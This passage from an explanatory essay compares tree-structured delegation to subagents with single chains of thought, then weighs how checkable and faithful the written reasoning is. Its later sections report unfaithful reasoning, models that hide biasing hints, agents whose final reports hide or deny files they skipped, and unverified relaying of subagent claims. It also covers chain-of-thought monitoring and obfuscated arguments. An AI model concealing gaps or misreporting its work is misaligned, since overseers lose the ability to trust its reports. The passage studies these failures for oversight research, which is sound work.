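A model that sees the full transcript can imitate one that sees only the current subproblem by working out which part of the transcript belongs to that subproblem. This provably makes the rule longer by at most a constant factor, plus a constant. If it doubled the rule's length *k*, twice as much data would make up for it. Seeing the full transcript is therefore only a small handicap on familiar kinds of problem.

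The bound doesn't cover unfamiliar cases, where the simplest rule that fits the training data may be a shortcut that stops working. To test this, the researchers planted six shortcuts in the training data. In one, the answer was true or false depending on whether its position in the transcript was odd or even. After they broke this pattern, the full-view model scored 9.7%, and 90.3% of its answers still followed the shortcut. The isolated model scored 99.7%. Across the six tests, the full-view model scored at most 14.7% and the isolated model at least 86.0%.

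This is strong evidence that isolation can improve what a model learns, even when it saves no tokens. But the researchers planted shortcuts that always worked in training, and ordinary text probably contains few shortcuts that reliable. For the main length and shortcut tests, they also trained each model until its accuracy levelled off, so some models may have received more training than others.

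### Equal windows, tokens and time

Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, compared the two approaches on several measures. Their task was Countdown, which is like the Game of 24 but with a different target for each puzzle. They trained small models from scratch on 500,000 searches. Some models searched in a single chain. Others could write a "spawn" command to launch several children in parallel, each with text that the parent chose, and each child ended with a "join" command that returned a message. By the definition in *ThreadWeaver* (2025), a later system of this kind, no child can read another's work before the join.

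| What the methods had in common | Chain of thought | Parent and children |
|---|---|---|
| A window of about 4,000 tokens | 60.0% | 83.4% |
| About 20,000 tokens in total | 66.6% | 80.1% |
| About five seconds per puzzle | 57.3% | 75.2% |

The first row compares the models at equal context window size, but the model with children wrote more tokens in total. Reinforcement learning had raised its score from 75.5% to 83.4%, mainly by teaching it to launch more children. When Pan and colleagues fixed the number of children at ten, the same training raised accuracy only from 83.2% to 83.3%.

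The second row is closest to equal compute. Because 20,000 tokens don't fit in the context window, the recursive model was compared with a majority vote among seven independent chains. Independent chains can duplicate work, so a single chain that deletes its finished work, as PENCIL does, might have done better. With fewer than about 4,000 tokens, an ordinary single chain did better than the recursive model, which used part of its budget to launch and join children.

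In the third row, the chain had one graphics processor and the children had up to seven more, so the methods used equal time but unequal hardware. All three results also concern search, so they provide little evidence about splitting a question into parts that all matter.

### One agent against several

Companies often compare a team of agents with a single agent without matching the number of tokens they use. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on its internal research test. Anthropic also said, in passages quoted by Willison (2025), that agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The team therefore probably used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent.

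Those extra tokens may explain much of the gain. The blog post *Multi-Agent Systems Are Really About Designing Parallel Work* reports Anthropic's finding that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of web research. One agent might not have used four times as many tokens equally well, though, because its context window held 200,000 tokens and a team of agents can read far more than that in total.

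Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and five kinds of team the same cap on reasoning tokens. The questions required several linked facts, which the models had to know already. In the design most like the transit program, a planner split the question, workers solved the parts in parallel, and another call combined their answers. These are the average scores over four models and two sets of questions:

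| Cap on reasoning tokens | One agent | Subtasks in parallel | Best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 39.9% | 42.3% |

On average, the teams beat the single agent only with a cap of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Above that, splitting the question was consistently worse than leaving it whole, though some other team designs nearly matched the single agent. The single agent often used fewer tokens than the teams because it tended to stop before reaching the cap. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cap of 1,000, it wrote about half as much reasoning as a team whose members worked in sequence. The cap also excluded the tokens that each agent read, and including them would have made the comparison even less favorable to the teams.

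Tran and Kiela offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so an ideal reasoner would always prefer to have the full context.

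The inequality is correct, but it is of limited use here because it ignores the computation that reasoning requires. A list of 1,024 numbers contains all the information about its sum, but the sum is much easier to compute from the totals of the list's two halves. The argument also assumes that one agent can hold the whole context and use it well. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random tokens or blanks, a team of agents working in sequence overtook the single agent. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic only narrowed the single agent's lead.

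Results are more varied for agents that act in an environment. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design with the same tools, prompts and compute. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator achieved a relative improvement of 80.8% over one agent. On PlanCraft, a planning test in which each step depends on earlier ones, every team design did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Kim and colleagues attribute this to splitting a fixed budget among several agents, leaving each too little for reasoning.

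PlanCraft and TextCraft-Synth both involve crafting items in a game, but on TextCraft-Synth the recursive agents of Gandhi and colleagues did far better than their single agents. This is compatible with the PlanCraft results, because Gandhi and colleagues trained their agents to delegate and didn't limit them to the single agent's number of steps.

Agents in a team also use tokens to communicate. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token efficiency changes non-linearly as a team grows, and that structured coordination helps control the overhead. A tree is one such structure. It connects ten agents with nine links, whereas connecting every pair would take 45.

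### When to use a chain and when to use a tree

A single chain could imitate any tree by writing out each node's work in turn, if the model had an unlimited context window and used all of it perfectly. At equal tokens, a tree can therefore beat a chain only by avoiding some weakness of real models. The most obvious weakness is a context window that is too small, or in which the model reasons badly once it is nearly full. Another is reliance on shortcuts, which matters most when new problems are longer than those in training. A tree helps with these weaknesses if each part of the task needs only a little of the text and has a short answer. It also needs a model that can split tasks sensibly, and the Go model had an exact solver's splits to learn from.

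A tree can be worthwhile even when it uses more tokens, if elapsed time matters more than price. Anthropic's system could cut the time for complex research by up to 90% by running subagents and their tools in parallel. This only works when a task has parts that can be done independently. Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* quotes Anthropic as saying in 2025 that most coding tasks have fewer such parts than research does.

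A chain is usually better when the whole task fits comfortably in the context window and each step builds on the last, or when every node would have to read the same long document. It also does better when there is too little compute to cover the overhead of delegating, or when the model already does well alone. Kimi K2, for example, handled some lists better without the RLM scaffold. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower scores once a single agent was right more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from a statistical model that explained just 37% of the variation in performance, and it may differ for models trained to delegate.

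## Does splitting a question make the reasoning easier to check?

A tree that takes more compute than a chain of thought might still be worth using if it lets people see how the system reached its answer. This was part of HCH's appeal to alignment researchers. Nobody could read the whole tree, but a person could judge any single node, because each copy of Hugh does only a short piece of work. Ought hoped for the same from programs and called factored cognition a prerequisite for making a language model's reasoning explicit enough to supervise.

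Checking the written steps is useful only if those steps led to the answer. A model might reach an answer first and then write a plausible argument for it. A reader who found no fault in the argument would learn little about how the model reached the answer.

### How researchers test written reasoning

Reasoning is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Nobody can read that process directly because it happens inside the network, so Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the written reasoning and recorded whether the answer changed. In one multiple-choice problem, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2% of all Huhulians own at least four. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the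 reasoning and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer depended on the written steps.

In another test, researchers cut the model's reasoning short and asked for an immediate answer. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, most of which the model could answer without reasoning.

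Each test can rule out only one kind of failure. A model may depend on every step it writes and still leave out a bias that shaped those steps. A model that corrects a planted mistake will look as if it had ignored its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks, but *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, so the effect of size is unsettled.

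### Separate contexts in 2023

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used these tests to compare a chain of thought with a small tree. A model related to Claude 1.3 answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions in three ways: by writing an ordinary chain of thought, by writing subquestions and answers in one continuous text, and by sending each subquestion to a fresh copy that couldn't see the original question. In the third method, the model could revise its list of subquestions as answers came back, and a last call used the answers to choose an option. For example, when asked whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model had one copy find the year for The Shins (1996) and another find the year for Paramore (2004).

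The researchers also tried to sway the model by having the user suggest a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the suggestion in the reasoning the researchers checked, so a fall in accuracy is a sign that the suggestion influenced its answers anyway.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
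| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The middle column helps separate the effect of isolation from the effect of writing subquestions. Writing subquestions alone made the model much more sensitive to mistakes, but it didn't protect the model from the user's suggestion. Separate contexts gave only partial protection, because the last call still received the suggestion and could ignore the subanswers.

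Isolation also reduced accuracy. The model scored 79.7% with no written reasoning. Chain of thought added 6.3 points to that score, while the tree added only 2.1. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes asked them again without fixing the problem. The experiment used one model, which is now very old, and four sets of fairly short questions. It is good evidence that isolation can make reasoning more faithful, but it can't show how large the effect is in current models.

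### What a child doesn't know

Suppose the mayor mentions a preference for the first transit design. If a model writes one chain of thought, that remark stays in its context, and each estimate can lean slightly towards the first design. The remark can't influence a copy that receives only the question "What would each design cost to maintain?" But the parent can reintroduce the bias by instead asking why the first design is cheaper to maintain.

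Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that telling a model to ignore information works less well than withholding it. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model decisions such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the applicant's race and gender. Telling GPT-4.1 to answer as if it didn't know these facts more than doubled the average gap between its answers and the ones it gave when it really didn't know them. When the models instead received the answer of a fresh copy that had seen only the redacted case, they mostly followed it, and the significant biases disappeared.

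The parent can still overrule the copy. In disputes between the user and another person, GPT-4.1 followed the blinded copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it didn't. But the copy's question and answer are both recorded, so a reader can see that the parent overruled it, whereas a bias inside a chain of thought may not be visible in the text.

In these tests, the researchers wrote the redacted questions themselves. When GPT-4.1 could decide whether to call a copy, it did so in at most 35% of the cases about race and gender, and it sometimes left in a pronoun that revealed the applicant's gender.

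A child that inherits its parent's whole conversation, like a fork in Claude Code, lacks this protection. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu (2026) found that some smaller models did worse with an inherited context because they acted on conclusions the parent had since abandoned.

### Can people rely on what current models write?

Much recent work asks whether written reasoning is monitorable, meaning that a monitor, usually another model, can use it to detect things like cheating. Reasoning can be monitorable without being completely faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips writing 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. Its reasoning is incomplete, but anyone who knows that fact can follow it.

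OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes most frontier reasoning models as "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Reading their reasoning was much more informative than reading only their actions and answers. Monitorability changed little over two large reinforcement-learning runs, which is modest evidence against the worry that outcome training will make reasoning unreadable. But neither run trained a tree of copies, so the result doesn't rule out parent and child copies developing a shorthand.

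These findings are less reassuring for a parent node, which usually gets only the child's answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases where 12 open-weight reasoning models had followed misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model acknowledged the hint in its private reasoning, the answer didn't mention it. In 11.8% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in neither place. A scaffold that keeps only the child's answer therefore loses much of the useful evidence.

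Outsiders also can't compare the newest models properly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reported in November that no leading developer publishes results from a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

### What gets lost in reports from subagents

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review large sets of files and compared the agents' final reports with logs of what they had read. In 1,200 of the runs, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. A file counted as opened if any agent in the run had read at least one line found only in that file.

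| | No subagents | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that missed at least one file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Of those, reports that hid or denied the gap | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Subagents made the reviews more thorough, and the share of all runs with a misleading report fell from 46% to about 31%. But when a review was incomplete, the report became even less likely to disclose that. One possible reason is that the root agent lacks information about what its subagents skipped. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

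Splitting a question can also hide failures from the parent. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested web searches in which parent and children ran on the same model and the children returned only their final answers. In one run, a child couldn't open a World Bank page and didn't say so, and the parent kept sending requests that hit the same problem. When a website refused access, agents that searched for themselves got 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% for parents that had to delegate.

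A person with the full trace can see what the parent missed. An ordinary program can also do some of the checking without judging the reasoning, for example by comparing a claim to have read 221 files with the files the agents opened.

### Nobody reads every node

Whether a large tree has too many nodes to check, which is the usual objection, depends on the model. On one task, Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-5 make about ten calls, few enough for a person to read the whole run, while Qwen3-Coder made hundreds or thousands.

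For larger runs, people can read a random sample of the nodes. If 50 of 1,000 nodes are faulty, a sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only one node is faulty, the same sample will miss it 94% of the time. Sampling is therefore useful for estimating how well a policy usually works, especially if every node runs the same one, but unreliable for certifying one important answer.

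A reader can also follow a wrong answer down from the root of the tree, as developers could with ICE's traces. In the tree of depth 10 with 88,573 nodes, the reader would check at most 31, because each level adds only three subanswers. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) automates a similar search by having a model compare each subtask's result with its goal and then examine the agents and steps behind any failure. In one example from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a reader blamed the wrong step when working from a raw log but found the right one from a structured graph of the same run.

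The search fails if the reader can't tell which subanswer is wrong. Suppose someone claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. They split the claim into a thousand smaller ones, each that the number has no factor in a certain range. Together, the ranges cover the numbers from 2 to its square root. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without finding a factor, so the reader knows that one of the thousand claims is false. But identifying which one means finding the factor, which may be practically impossible.

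*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arises in debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue so that a weaker judge can decide who is right. The paper proposes a remedy in which one system splits the claim into parts and the other only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. The proposal is theoretical, and existing self-calling programs don't include an opposing system to make these estimates.

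### Right answers to the wrong questions

The split can also be wrong even when every child answers its question correctly. Stojanovska and colleagues asked GPT-5 for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. The parent asked a child about the Lord Huron song of the same name, and the child correctly replied 2015. On books too recent for its training data, GPT-5 scored 91% when it did the search itself and 60% when it had to delegate.

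A reviewer who sampled only the child call would find nothing wrong. The mistake is obvious in the parent call, where the user's question is about a book but the subquestion is about a song. Reviewers should therefore check how each parent split its question as well as how each child answered.

A missing subquestion is harder to notice. If the transit tree had no branch about risk, every node might still be sensible, and the reviewer would have to think of risk unprompted. Ought's judges had the same trouble with film reviews when the evidence that mattered wasn't in their quotations. Checking a split can require understanding the whole question, which the tree was supposed to make unnecessary.

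### Long reasoning inside a node

A node is easy to check only if its own work is short, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it returns one line. *Think, But Don't Overthink* describes a run in which DeepSeek v3.2 spent more than 12 minutes printing step-by-step essays from its sub-calls. The logs also showed it making new calls to verify answers it had already found. With a tree of such nodes, the reader has to check many chains of thought instead of one.

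OpenAI's results partly address this concern, because models that thought for longer tended to be easier to monitor. A monitoring model can read long reasoning without tiring, but people then have to trust the monitor. OpenAI also found that a small model thinking for longer can roughly match a larger model thinking briefly and be easier to monitor, but this takes more computation. A developer could therefore build the tree from small models, although each node would then write even more.

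The more direct solution is to limit each node's reasoning so that the program has to break hard questions into visible subquestions. This would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, as in the 2023 experiment. None of these studies measured whether people find more mistakes in such a tree than in a single chain of thought in the same reading time.
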